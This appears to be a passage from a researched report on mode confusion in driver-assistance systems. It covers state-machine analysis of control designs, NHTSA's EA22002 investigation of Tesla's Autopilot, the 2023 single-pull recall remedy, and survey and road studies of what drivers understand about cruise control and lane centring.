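| Swerves around debris | Cruise only | Manual | Off |
| Lifts off the accelerator at the exit | Cruise only, so the car holds its speed | Manual, so the car slows | Off, so the car should slow |

In design A, after the swerve, the driver wrongly believes that the assistance is off. The driver doesn't notice the mistake at first, because the car responds to the accelerator much as it would in manual. At the exit, the driver lifts off the accelerator and is surprised when the car continues at motorway speed. The mismatch between the driver's belief and the actual mode ends only when the driver brakes or presses the button again.

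Bredereke and Lankenau illustrate the same delay with two small abstract machines whose states stop matching at the second input but whose behaviour differs only at the fourth. Anyone investigating a driver's complaint should therefore work backwards from the moment the driver was surprised, because the control assignment that caused the surprise may have acted several minutes earlier.

Design B has few enough cases to check by hand. Car and driver can be in only two combinations: the car is in manual and the driver thinks the system is "off", or the car is in cruise plus steering and the driver thinks it is "on". Three actions are possible from each, and all six cases lead back to one of those two combinations, so no sequence of these actions can mislead this driver. Design B still has a cruise-only mode, perhaps as a choice in a menu, but none of the three actions leads to it.

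That does not make B the better design, because other drivers have other beliefs.

| Driver's belief about turning the wheel | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| It turns everything off | Wrong: the car still holds its speed | Right |
| It stops only the steering | Right | Wrong: the car slows |
| It might do either, so it is best to check | No surprise | No surprise |

The driver in the last row does not count as confused because Bredereke and Lankenau define mode confusion as the system doing something the user had ruled out, or failing to do something the user expected. A driver who knows that they don't know what the system will do can't be wrong in either way. But Bredereke and Lankenau also warn that people soon have too many possibilities to keep track of. "Be ready for either" may be good advice for the first days after an update, but it is a poor substitute for a design that drivers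 can predict.

A mismatch between belief and mode is only one of the things to look for. Degani and Heymann, whose work Bredereke and Lankenau also survey, combine the two machines and search for three kinds of trouble:

- In an error state, the driver believes the car is in a different mode from the actual one, as after the swerve in design A.
- In a blocking state, an action is available that the driver does not know about. Version 14 of FSD created one for anyone unaware that the new screen button also works while the car is moving.
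- In an augmenting state, the driver expects an action that does not exist, like the separate command for cruise control that owners missed in the redesigned Model Y.

The analysis so far leaves out the display, which could correct a wrong belief. Rushby tested the effect of a display by modeling a pilot who sometimes misremembered whether capture was armed but had a light that was on exactly when it was. If the pilot looked at the light before every action, the program found no surprises in the corrected design. In theory, an icon would also prevent surprises in design A if the driver read it before lifting off the accelerator. But a driver approaching an exit has other things to look at, and the simulator experiment with Renault employees suggests that some would miss the icon.

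### When practice causes the error

Suppose the car has had design A for three years and an update installs design B overnight. The driver believed that turning the wheel stopped only the automatic steering, which was correct under design A and confirmed on many drives. The next morning that belief is wrong, even though the driver still remembers how design A worked.

After the same update, the driver who thought only in terms of on and off is right, having been wrong for three years. The drivers who had learned the old design best now misunderstand the system. If the two groups are equally large, the share of drivers with a correct understanding is the same before and after the update, even though every driver's understanding has become either right or wrong when it wasn't before. An assessor who compares only the averages would conclude that the update had no effect on understanding.

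Changing what the button does can be more dangerous than changing what the wheel does. For example, an update might change a button so that one press, which used to start both cruise control and steering, starts only cruise control, and steering needs two. A driver who presses once out of habit feels the car take over the speed as usual and may assume that it is steering too. On a straight road, it could take a few seconds for the car to drift far enough for the driver to notice that it isn't. The opposite change, which adds unwanted steering, is easier to feel through the wheel.

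Telling drivers about the change does not fully solve the problem, because they may still act out of habit. Norman uses the term "capture error" for a slip in which a familiar routine replaces the action a person intended. In his own example, he meant to stop at the fish shop on the way home from the university but missed the turn and arrived "home, fishless", even though he knew where he had meant to go. He also quotes the psychologist James Reason, who found that people are more likely to slip into a routine the more often and the more recently they have performed it. Heavy users of driver assistance should therefore be especially prone to such slips just after an update.

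After an update, two drivers can make the same mistaken press for different reasons. One has not heard of the change and will repeat the error until something corrects their understanding of the control. The other has read the release note and intends the new action but performs the old one, most likely when busy with something else. A better announcement helps the first driver, but the second needs clear feedback because, as Norman points out, people catch a slip only when they can perceive a difference between what they expected and what happened.

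It also helps to choose control assignments that are hard to mix up. *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, an excerpt from *Designing with the Mind in Mind*, includes Norman's later advice to avoid overlapping command sequences because they make capture errors more likely. One press for cruise control and two for steering overlap because the shorter command is the beginning of the longer one. Separate buttons would avoid this problem, but they take up space and give drivers one more thing to learn.

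Drivers take longer to replace old habits for actions they rarely perform. Someone who uses the assistance every day will practise a new button press many times in the first week. The same person may swerve around an obstacle only a few times a year, so a wrong expectation about what the assistance does next could survive for months. An assessor should therefore pay particular attention to changes that affect rare actions.

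### Rental cars and households with two cars

People also carry habits from one machine to another. Norman collected reports of people who reached for the movable carriage on a typewriter that did not have one, or who typed one program's end-of-text symbol into programs that did not use it. A driver in a rental car is in a similar position, because the steering wheel and buttons look familiar but may work differently.

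Airlines face this problem when pilots move between aircraft. Rushby suggested checking a pilot's mental model of one type, such as the Airbus A320, against the actual behaviour of another, such as the A340. The conversion course would then cover any differences. The same comparison works for old and new software, or for a driver's own car and a hired one. Unlike pilots, who must take the course, people who rent cars can drive away without reading anything.

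The problem lasts longer in a household with two different cars than it does after an update, when the old habit gets no more practice and should gradually fade. If one car has design A and the other has design B, every trip in one keeps alive a habit that is wrong in the other. A driver used to A will be surprised when B slows, and a driver used to B will be surprised when A holds its speed, so the comparison has to be run both ways.

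Drivers can mistake the mode even in a single car if two people share it. One of them may read the release note or change a setting and forget to tell the other, who then doesn't know about the change even if the carmaker announced it carefully.

### Possible errors and likely ones

Model checking finds sequences that could mislead a driver, but it does not measure how often they occur. A swerve followed by an exit might happen to one driver every week and to another once in ten years. Some of the sequences may be impossible. Rushby's description, for example, allowed the aircraft to reach its target altitude before it came near it. He accepted such false alarms because a loose description includes everything a stricter one would allow, so if the loose one reveals no surprises, the stricter one has none either. An assessor still has to work out how often drivers go through each sequence and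 what happens when they do. Records of crashes after an override can help show what happens.

Published research provides little evidence of how often drivers mistake the mode. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 103 most relevant of 1,051 publications. Most of the studies took place in simulators or laboratories, and the only long-term study of everyday use followed Tesla drivers for six months. The review also found no common terminology for modes, which makes it harder to apply one study's findings to another car.

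The result also depends on what the analyst assumes the driver believes. Shaikh and Krishnan used model checking on a convoy of vehicles with adaptive cruise control and tired drivers. They said that they had not validated their driver model and treated it as a record of their assumptions. Because they had no study showing how fatigue and difficult terrain combine, they ran the program with several possible formulas. An assessor who does not know what drivers believe can similarly test a handful of plausible beliefs, as in the table above. If a design fails under most of them, it has a problem regardless of what a later survey of drivers finds.

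Measuring drivers' beliefs would be better, but Bredereke and Lankenau call this notoriously difficult and expensive, partly because people keep learning and forgetting. They quote a partial answer from Rushby, who argues that most reported surprises come from a design so poor that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". If so, the analyst hardly needs to know what any particular operator believes. That argument is weaker for software updates, because designs A and B are both simple enough to learn and the driver is wrong only because they learned the other one. An assessor therefore needs to know which design drivers had before and how well they had learned it.

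The method also leaves out attention. Bredereke and Lankenau mention a criticism by Hourizi and Johnson, who argue that people tend to notice whatever confirms the mode they already think the system is in. A driver who is sure that the car is steering may look at a grey icon without taking it in, but the state machines would represent that driver as having noticed it.

An observer also can't infer a driver's beliefs from behaviour alone. Plum and Shi give the example of a driver who answers a text message while using a Level 2 system. The driver may think that the car has taken over responsibility, or may know that it hasn't and decide to take the risk. A driver with mistaken beliefs can also do the right thing by luck or because the display prompted it. Plum and Shi know of no standard way to measure awareness of driving modes, and they recommend combining several measures so that one can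 rule out explanations that another leaves open.

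## The 2023 Autopilot recall and the single-pull setting

A US crash investigation provides the fullest public record of drivers losing track of a car's mode. In August 2021, NHTSA began looking into eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with lane centring engaged, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). In June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to a deeper investigation, EA22002. In a different group of the crashes it reviewed, the driver had switched off the steering assistance by moving the wheel, apparently by accident, and the car had kept its speed with nobody steering.

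Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The remedy included a setting that lets drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two.

### Crashes with cruise control still on

According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), by August 2023 the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. It set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not on. Nearly a quarter of the remaining 467 crashes (111) followed an inadvertent steering override, in which the driver cancelled lane centring but cruise control stayed on.

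The evidence is firmer for 55 of the 111, for which investigators studied video, event data recorders and vehicle logs in detail. For the other 56, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

Drivers overrode the system in one of two ways. Some turned the wheel hard enough to pass the threshold for taking over, and the car then drifted out of its lane. Others made intermittent inputs that together changed the car's heading. Usually the car ran off the road without hitting another vehicle first.

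Tesla's instructions help explain such an accident. If the car does not detect the driver's hands, it displays a message asking for a slight turning force on the wheel. The Model S owner's manual says to turn the wheel "very lightly", without enough force to take over the steering. Depending on how hard the driver turns, the same movement either confirms that the driver is present or switches off the automated steering. NHTSA does not report how many of the 111 crashes began with a driver responding to that message.

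In 43 of the 55 crashes studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. A driver looking ahead with both hands on the wheel would normally notice the drift in that time and correct it, so these drivers were probably not paying much attention. NHTSA similarly names the driver's disengagement, combined with Autopilot's design, as the key contributor.

The crashes are therefore imperfect evidence of mode confusion. Some drivers may have believed that the car was still steering, while others may have been reading a phone and had no belief about the mode. The logs record the force on the wheel and the state of the system. Investigators had to infer the rest, which is why NHTSA writes that drivers "may have" cancelled the steering inadvertently or unknowingly.

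The 111 crashes also do not give a rate, because NHTSA does not report how many accidental overrides ended harmlessly. The true number of crashes is probably higher than 111. Tesla's cars mostly report a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA estimates that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Override crashes tend to be too mild to trigger a report. NHTSA recorded no deaths in any of the 111 and one injury in the 55 it studied in detail, whereas 13 of the 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path were fatal.

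### What other makers' cars do when the driver steers

NHTSA also tested Level 2 systems from other makers. Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to steer and switched lane centring off if they steered anyway. The other systems let drivers steer, suspended lane centring while they did, and then resumed it automatically.

In those cars, a driver who leans on the wheel by accident should get the steering assistance back a moment later. This deals with accidental overrides more directly than designs A and B in the previous section, neither of which restores the assistance automatically.

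Letting the steering assistance resume without a command also has a drawback. A driver who intends to keep steering, perhaps because the lane markings are misleading, may be surprised to feel the car steering again. NHTSA does not name the makers whose cars behave this way or give a count of their override crashes, so its comparison does not show how many crashes the difference in design prevents.

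NHTSA's second objection to Autopilot's steering behaviour was that it could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. If any attempt to adjust the car's path switches the assistance off, drivers learn to leave the wheel alone.

The investigators also compared how easy the systems were to switch on. NHTSA concluded in its *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024) that Autopilot "invited greater driver confidence" through its strong control over the car and its ease of engagement, but did too little to keep drivers attentive. The agency did not publish a measure of that ease, such as the number of actions or seconds each system requires. The first item of Tesla's remedy made Autopilot easier to engage, even though NHTSA counted easy engagement as part of the problem.

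### One pull instead of two

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023, after seven weeks of meetings with NHTSA. It did not accept the agency's analysis and said it was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. But it acknowledged that the risk of a collision might rise if drivers failed to recognise that lane centring had been cancelled.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the remedy's five parts. The first, under the heading "Mode confusion", is the single-pull setting, the only part that changes a control assignment. The other four concern attention: larger and higher warnings on the Model 3 and Model Y, closer monitoring just after a driver starts Autopilot, stricter checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings.

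The table follows a driver who starts both functions and later pushes the wheel too hard without noticing.

| Moment | Double Pull | Single Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Starting both functions | Two quick pulls; one pull starts cruise control alone | One pull |
| The driver pushes the wheel too hard | Lane centring stops, cruise control stays on | Both stop |
| The next few seconds | The car holds its speed and may drift | The car slows and may drift |
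| What might alert the driver | Chime, change of icon, the drift itself | The same, plus the slowdown |

The slowdown is the essential part of the change. Cars already had the chime and the icon, and drivers still crashed. People can feel a car slow down through the seat even when they are looking at something else, and Sarter and Woods recommended this kind of signal for pilots.

The driver still has to steer while the car slows down. Suppose the car decelerates at 2 m/s², which is fairly firm for a car with nobody on the brake. Two seconds after an override at 65 mph, it has slowed by about 9 mph and travelled about 54 metres. If the crash would have come at four seconds, the driver has roughly two seconds left to look up, work out what has happened and turn the wheel. Some drivers would manage that, and a slower crash is less harmful for those who don't. The setting would help much less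 in a crash that comes one second after the override, and NHTSA does not break down the 43 fastest crashes any further.

Drivers who steer on purpose feel the same slowdown. The Model Y owner who complained to NHTSA in 2025 found it dangerous in heavy traffic. Deliberate overrides almost certainly outnumber accidental ones, since drivers cancel lane centring every time they change lanes by hand. Single Pull therefore makes many ordinary manoeuvres slightly worse to prevent a rare crash. That may well be worthwhile, but judging it requires knowing how often each kind of override happens.

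### What the single pull leaves out

According to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2023.44.30.2* (2023), the setting is in a menu called Autopilot Activation. The notes also warn that, with Single Pull, pulling the stalk will "bypass" cruise control if the driver has chosen lane centring in the menu, and will bypass both cruise control and lane centring if the driver has chosen FSD.

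On Double Pull, a driver can start with cruise control, see how the car handles the road and then decide whether to add steering. Single Pull removes that step, which makes the steering assistance easier to start. Drivers are less likely to miss that the assistance has ended, but more likely to start it without fully intending to.

Single Pull does, however, remove one danger. A columnist wrote in Torque News' *Tesla Software Update Simplifies Autopilot* that he often pulled the stalk twice but got only cruise control, and had to pull twice again. He noticed, but a driver who did not would be travelling at motorway speed in a car that was not steering itself. One columnist's experience can't show how common the failed double pull was.

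Tesla described the change differently in the recall entry of the same release notes, as an added option "to help simplify activation and disengagement". The entry does not mention accidental overrides or that the car will slow down to alert the driver. An owner content with two pulls would have had no reason to think the choice affected safety.

One page of Tesla's Model S manual could mislead even a careful reader. It first explains correctly how the two settings differ after a steering override, but a second note further down says, without any condition, that cruise control "remains active" if the driver starts steering. The second note seems to predate the setting. A driver who has chosen Single Pull and reads only that note will wrongly expect cruise control to stay on.

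The setting also existed before Tesla filed the recall. Tesla North's *Tesla Debuts 'Single Pull Autosteer' Feature for Cars with Stalks* (2023) reports that owners were seeing it in mid-November, four weeks earlier. Tessie's *Version 2023.27.12* preserves the notes for a version of FSD Beta, which include the sentence about simplifying activation almost word for word.

Tesla may have released the setting early in response to NHTSA, since the meetings had begun on 16 October. It may equally have been working on the setting for other reasons and then offered it as part of the remedy. Tesla North suggested at the time that Tesla was matching its other cars to newer ones without a stalk, which already started lane centring with one press of a button.

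### NHTSA's objections

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed EA22002 and opened recall query RQ24009 to examine whether the remedy worked. In its letter to Tesla on 6 May, the agency raised three objections to the single-pull setting. It was not the default on cars that had received the remedy as an update, so the owner had to find the menu and turn it on. Drivers could easily turn it off again. NHTSA's test centre also found that they could change the setting while driving.

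The first objection matters most, because a driver inattentive enough to miss an override seems unlikely to look for a setting that would help. It is unclear from the letter whether Tesla made Single Pull the default on newly built cars.

That drivers can reverse the setting is a weaker complaint on its own, because a driver who tries it and dislikes the slowdown may have a sound reason to go back. Letting people change it while the car is moving is worse. A passenger tapping through menus could alter what happens the next time the driver turns the wheel, and neither of them might think about the change again until then.

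Making Single Pull optional was defensible, because switching two million cars to it overnight would have turned drivers' correct habits into errors. But the original problem remains for everyone who doesn't turn the setting on. Tesla could have avoided both problems by showing each owner a short explanation and requiring a choice before the next use of Autopilot.

Tesla did impose the setting on cars with FSD enabled. Not a Tesla App's *Statistics Overview* includes a note to owners that these cars use Single Pull by default. The site also lists Tesla's new requirement that they use it as an undocumented feature of update 2023.44.30.30. Owners who wanted only cruise control had to select it in the menu, which disabled FSD. Making Single Pull the default was therefore technically possible, although NHTSA had excluded FSD from the systems covered by its letter.

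Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy" and see whether NHTSA would accept it. Nothing public shows what Tesla intended, but an optional setting that the company had already released fits that description. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Insurance Journal, which noted Tesla's long-standing position that Autopilot is for an attentive driver with hands on the wheel. An accidental override is seldom dangerous for such a driver, but NHTSA complained that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive and their hands on the wheel.

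NHTSA also worried about how long the remedy would last. Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that occurs after a driver turns on Autopilot. A carmaker that fixes a defect by wireless update can change the fix the same way, so an assessor has to check the current software as well as the version that first contained the fix.

### Five crashes after the remedy

By then, NHTSA had found 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed, and five of them followed an inadvertent override. The table compares them with the earlier crashes.

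| Type of crash | Before the recall | Share | With the remedy installed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 45% | 9 | 45% |
| The car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 31% | 6 | 30% |
| Inadvertent steering override | 111 | 24% | 5 | 25% |

The shares are almost identical, as one would expect if the remedy had either done nothing or reduced all three types of crash equally. With only 20 crashes, five of them override crashes, the underlying share of override crashes could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a half. To find out whether crashes had become rarer, NHTSA needed the number of miles cars had driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy, and it asked Tesla for those figures week by week.

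The definition of an override crash makes the five cases harder to interpret. NHTSA labels these crashes "Cancel Autosteer, keep TACC" (TACC is Tesla's abbreviation for its cruise control). With Single Pull, an override cancels both functions, so no crash in a car on that setting can fit the label. If NHTSA applied the label strictly, all five cars were on Double Pull, with the remedy switched off, and the crashes are not evidence of how well Single Pull works when it is on.

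The definition would mislead in the opposite direction if every owner adopted Single Pull. Crashes of this type would disappear from the table even if just as many drivers accidentally overrode the steering and ran off the road. A fair test would count every road departure that follows a steering override, whether or not cruise control stayed on.

### The questions Tesla had to answer

NHTSA devoted one of the letter's 17 numbered requests to the single-pull setting. Among other things, it asked Tesla for:

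- an explanation of how the setting addresses the defect
- the human-factors principles behind the design, and how Tesla had validated it, including any tests with human participants
- any prediction of the percentage of relevant crashes that the setting would prevent, with the calculation
- every related study, survey, simulation or test, whether finished, under way or planned
- the reasons for letting owners return to Double Pull and for not making Single Pull the default
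- what Tesla had told owners about the setting, and when
- the number of cars with the setting on and off in each week since the remedy appeared, by model and model year

In a separate request, NHTSA asked for every job title on Tesla's human-factors staff since the system began, the number of people in each role, the experience required, and an explanation for any position that no longer existed.

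These are good questions to put to any carmaker that changes its controls. The weekly count is especially useful because it separates cars that could use the new assignment from those that do. But NHTSA did not expressly ask how many steering overrides had taken place. Without that number, it would be hard to tell whether overrides had become less dangerous under Single Pull or just less common.

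The public completion figures cannot supply the missing information. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla counted 1,821,966 cars as remedied in its first quarterly report in 2024 and 2,007,492 of 2,031,220, nearly 99%, by the end of 2025. Such a figure would be a nearly complete answer for an ordinary recall, in which a mechanic replaces a part.

In this recall, the completion figure mostly reflects which software is on the car. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* tells owners of cars with a cabin camera and newer hardware that if the car has version 2023.44.30 or later, it "has been remedied" and they need do nothing more. A car can therefore count as remedied while still on Double Pull, with the same response to an accidental override as before the recall. The completion figure doesn't show what share of cars have Single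 Pull switched on.

Tesla sent its first answers on 1 July 2024 and requested confidential treatment for all of them. No public version is available, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) gave Tesla until 28 August to answer the questions about the single-pull setting and human-factors staff, because the agency had introduced a new system for uploading documents. A second memo with the same title, dated 27 August 2024, allowed another week for attachments to a different answer.

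No later document from the case has been found, nor have Tesla's weekly counts. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a third-party copy of the agency's list, still showed RQ24009 as open in April 2026. NHTSA had begun asking two years earlier whether a setting that owners must find and switch on themselves is an adequate remedy.

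## Testing what drivers understand

NHTSA asked Tesla how it had tested the single-pull setting on people, but Tesla's answers are confidential. Published research shows roughly how such a test works. In recent years, researchers have questioned several thousand drivers about Level 2 systems and watched a few dozen use them on real roads. Many of those drivers were wrong about what the car would do next.

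### Four kinds of test

A questionnaire is the cheapest test. Researchers can use it to reach a thousand owners within weeks and to ask about events that an observer might wait months to see, such as a swerve at motorway speed. But the question draws the driver's attention to the problem, so someone who answers correctly that cruise control stays on after a swerve may not think of it while swerving. If a question has only two possible answers, a driver who guesses will be right about half the time.

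A researcher in the passenger seat can instead ask during the drive which mode the car is in, or have the driver think aloud. This shows what the driver believes at the moment it matters. But the question makes the driver look at the display, so the answer may be more accurate than the driver's belief was before the question. In a simulator, the researcher can freeze the scene before asking, but that interrupts the driving.

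Cameras can record a driver's eyes and hands without interrupting the driver, but the recordings are easy to misread. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, filmed 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. One group of nine would have seemed attentive to anyone who looked only at their hands, because they had both hands off the wheel for no more than 2% of the time that lane centring was on. But they also spent about a third of that time handling a phone, the car's controls, food or something else.

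The remaining method is to stage a mode change and time the driver's response. This comes closest to the real danger. However, a slow response can come from tiredness or distraction as well as from a wrong belief, as van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO. Drivers may also respond quickly only because they were about to steer anyway. Staging a surprise in traffic would be reckless, so researchers use simulators and test tracks, where people expect something to happen.

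Like Plum and Shi, van der Ploeg and colleagues favour combining methods. They describe a test, proposed by Kurpiers and colleagues in 2020, that uses a questionnaire to measure what drivers know and gaze and driving data to measure what they do. The test takes much longer than a survey and is hard to run with many people, which helps explain why most of the large numbers below come from questionnaires.

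### After the brake, the wheel and the accelerator

Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 838 licensed drivers online, mostly in the United States and Britain, for *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* Just over a quarter had used both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. The respondents imagined driving with a Level 2 system on and then pressing the brake, turning the wheel or pressing the accelerator. For each action, they said whether the driver or the car would mainly control speed, distance and steering afterwards. The table gives the share who answered "the driver".

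| Driver's action | Speed | Distance | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | 87.4% | 84.8% | 76.9% |
| Turns the wheel | 46.1% | 47.1% | 93.9% |
| Presses the accelerator | 86.4% | 73.0% | 44.4% |

Most people expected to take over whatever their hand or foot was controlling, but they disagreed about the rest. They split almost evenly on what happens to the car's speed after the driver turns the wheel, which is what the single-pull setting changes.

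An even split may mean that half the respondents are sure of one answer and half of the other, or that nearly all of them are guessing. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of confidence, but people who sign up for a survey may prefer to give an answer even when unsure. A confidence rating for each reply would have helped to distinguish confident answers from guesses.

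The researchers also checked the owner's manuals of nine brands, including Audi, Hyundai, Tesla, Toyota and Volvo. In all nine cars, cruise control stayed on after the driver turned the wheel, so about half of the respondents were wrong about all nine. The steering results are harder to interpret. Only five of the nine cars switched the steering assistance off, although 94% of respondents expected the driver to be steering. But the question was who would "mainly" steer, and a driver turning the wheel with the assistance still on could reasonably answer "I would".

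The Tesla in that comparison was a 2023 Model 3. On a Tesla set to Single Pull, turning the wheel now stops cruise control too. A respondent who gave the wrong answer in early 2023 would be right about such a car today without having learned anything. A questionnaire therefore needs an answer key for each software version and setting, and whoever runs it has to find out which version and setting the respondent's car has.

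### Owners and their own cars

General expectations help a designer choose a control assignment, but owners' beliefs about their own cars are more useful for judging an update. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 American owners, about 315 each for Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan (including Infiniti). They showed the owners a video of someone steering gently from one side of the lane to the other and asked how their own system would respond.

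In the Tesla and GM cars, this manoeuvre switches lane centring off. The GM system switches back on by itself, but only once the driver has re-centred the car and the system detects the lane lines. In the Ford and Nissan cars, lane centring stays on. Most owners of all four makes believed that theirs would stay on, and only a small minority in each group thought it would switch off fully.

Ford owners were right somewhat more often than the others, but the four groups gave similar answers. This suggests that many of the Ford and Nissan owners who were right had not learned the answer from their cars, but expected what nearly everyone expects and happened to own cars that work that way. The same expectation is risky for a Tesla owner, because a driver who thinks that lane centring stays on after a push on the wheel has no reason to check the icon afterwards. Experience had not corrected this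 expectation among the Tesla owners, who had had their cars for 21 months on average. About three quarters of them used Autopilot on every drive or almost every drive.

The sample may even have been better informed than owners in general. To enter the survey, people had to find information such as the set speed and whether the car was helping to steer on a picture of a dashboard. In all, 1,491 people passed this test and the same number failed. Some of those who failed probably had no such system, and the test was meant to exclude them. But it may also have excluded owners who could not read their own display.

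Many owners were also wrong about whether they could take their hands off the wheel. Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel, yet 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. GM's and Ford's systems allow hands-free driving on certain roads, but 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners thought theirs did not allow it for that long.

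Some owners don't know that their car has a driver-assistance function. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 Americans whose cars, according to a catalogue, came with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. Of these, 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4% said it had no lane-keeping assistance. Some drivers in the 838-person survey had also answered "I don't know if I use it", and in *I don’t know if I use it*, Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2025) reanalysed the data to find out who they were.

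Every car in the 2026 study should have had both functions, so the only mistake the study could detect was a driver saying that the car lacked one. A driver who said yes to everything would have scored perfectly. The study could not measure the more dangerous mistake of trusting steering assistance that the car doesn't have.

Wrong answers were more common among owners who lacked information or had never tried the function. Owners who were both right and confident more often mentioned having used the function, having received clear feedback from the car or having had an explanation from the dealer. Mohammad and colleagues therefore suggest guiding drivers through their first use to prevent some mode confusion. A survey can't prove that this would work, because curious owners may both try more functions and know more about them.

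### What a display can teach

In *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding of driving control*, Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues tested whether better icons could correct drivers' mistaken expectations. They used 45 dashboard designs and recruited 1,080 people who had used Level 2 systems. The designs varied in their symbols for cruise control and lane centring and in their reminder to hold the wheel.

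Answers about the duty to keep hands on the wheel were correct 82.5% of the time with no reminder, 87.8% with an icon of hands on a wheel, and 94.4% with both the icon and the text "Keep hands on steering wheel". Compared with no reminder, the icon and text together cut the share of wrong answers by about two thirds.

The symbols for cruise control and lane centring had no significant effect, and people's answers about who was controlling speed and steering varied widely whichever symbols they saw. Part of the reason may be that anyone can follow the instruction "keep your hands on the wheel", while a coloured steering wheel only helps people who already know how the car shares the steering with them. An assessor should therefore not accept a mode icon as proof that drivers know what the mode does, or a good score on the hands-on question as proof that they understand the rest.

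System names may affect drivers' understanding more. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed 37 employees of Germany's federal road research institute one of two sets of displays with identical icons and colours. One set called a Level 2 system "Premium Cruise". The other called it "Assisted Mode" and displayed the message "Please supervise and correct" after activation. Across seven systems, from cruise control to remote driving, people who saw the plain names and messages answered 73% of questions about their own role correctly, compared with 50% in the other group. Six of the 19 people who saw the plain names could rank them by how much the car does, compared with none of the 18 who saw the marketing-style names.

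Except in the two remote-driving systems, the plain names always came with the messages, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the names from those of the messages. More than half of the better-informed group said they had relied on the messages. All the participants had just read an explanation of the different roles, so ordinary drivers would probably do worse with either set. Still, the result supports treating a new name or a new line of text as a change that needs testing, even when the car drives exactly as before.

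### On real roads

Van der Ploeg and colleagues summarise three early road studies that found mode confusion among Tesla drivers. Mica Endsley recorded six months of driving a Tesla Model S and reported in 2017 that mode confusion was the most frequent problem. The cruise control stalk was directly below the turn signal stalk, so the car sometimes sped up when she meant to change lanes. Banks and colleagues found in 2018 that even alert and well-motivated drivers were often wrong about which mode was on. In 2020, Wilson and colleagues described drivers who thought the car was steering when only cruise control, or nothing at all, was on. They often realised their mistake only when a researcher prompted them or the car did something unexpected. Tesla has since replaced much of that software and many of those controls, so these studies don't show how common the problem is now.

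In a more recent road study, 16 drivers took a modified Volvo XC90 onto a highway around Gothenburg. They could use both Volvo's Level 2 system and a simulated Level 3 system. At Level 3, the car drives and the person may look away until the car prompts them to take over. A researcher hidden in the back seat simulated this by driving the car. The participants thought aloud for about 45 minutes while cameras recorded them, and were interviewed afterwards.

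Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, counted 25 cases of mode confusion, in eight of the 16 drivers. Each driver used two dashboards, one of which the researchers had redesigned to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. Ten cases occurred with the older design and 15 with the new one. These numbers are too small to show that the redesign made things worse, but it did not solve the problem. The researchers traced 24 of the 25 cases to drivers' misunderstanding of what each system was for, although the test leader had explained both systems before the drive.

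Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, analysed the same drives with more attention to hands and feet. Five drivers took their hands off the wheel while using Level 2, on 11 occasions. On two of these occasions, the driver's hands hovered close to the wheel, as though the driver was testing the car. On the other nine, the driver may have thought the car was in Level 3, not taken in the instructions, or also been experimenting. Three drivers kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3. The researchers recorded this as mode confusion too, although a cautious driver might do it while knowing which mode was on.

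Another three drivers accidentally switched Level 2 off by pressing a pedal, six times in all. They noticed after a while but could not work out the cause. "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to," one of them said. After an update, people can learn a new control assignment from experience only if they can tell which of their actions produced the result. All of these drivers were new to the car, which had two kinds of automation, so half is not a sensible estimate for owners of an ordinary Level 2 car.

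The TNO researchers were their own test drivers. They read the manual of a BMW 740d, drew a diagram of its modes and the transitions between them, and then drove the car near Düsseldorf to check the diagram. When conditions allowed hands-free driving, the car only showed that the mode was ready, and it switched when the driver let go of the wheel. The researchers had wrongly concluded from the manual that the car would switch by itself.

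On another drive, the car was in its Level 3 mode in slow traffic when the vehicles ahead pulled away. The car signaled the driver to take over, and he pressed the accelerator to the floor. The car did not accelerate because he was touching the wheel too lightly for it to detect his hands. "I couldn't press the throttle, it would not accelerate?" he said. The car complied with UN rules for such systems, under which the accelerator ends the automated mode only if the driver is also holding the wheel.

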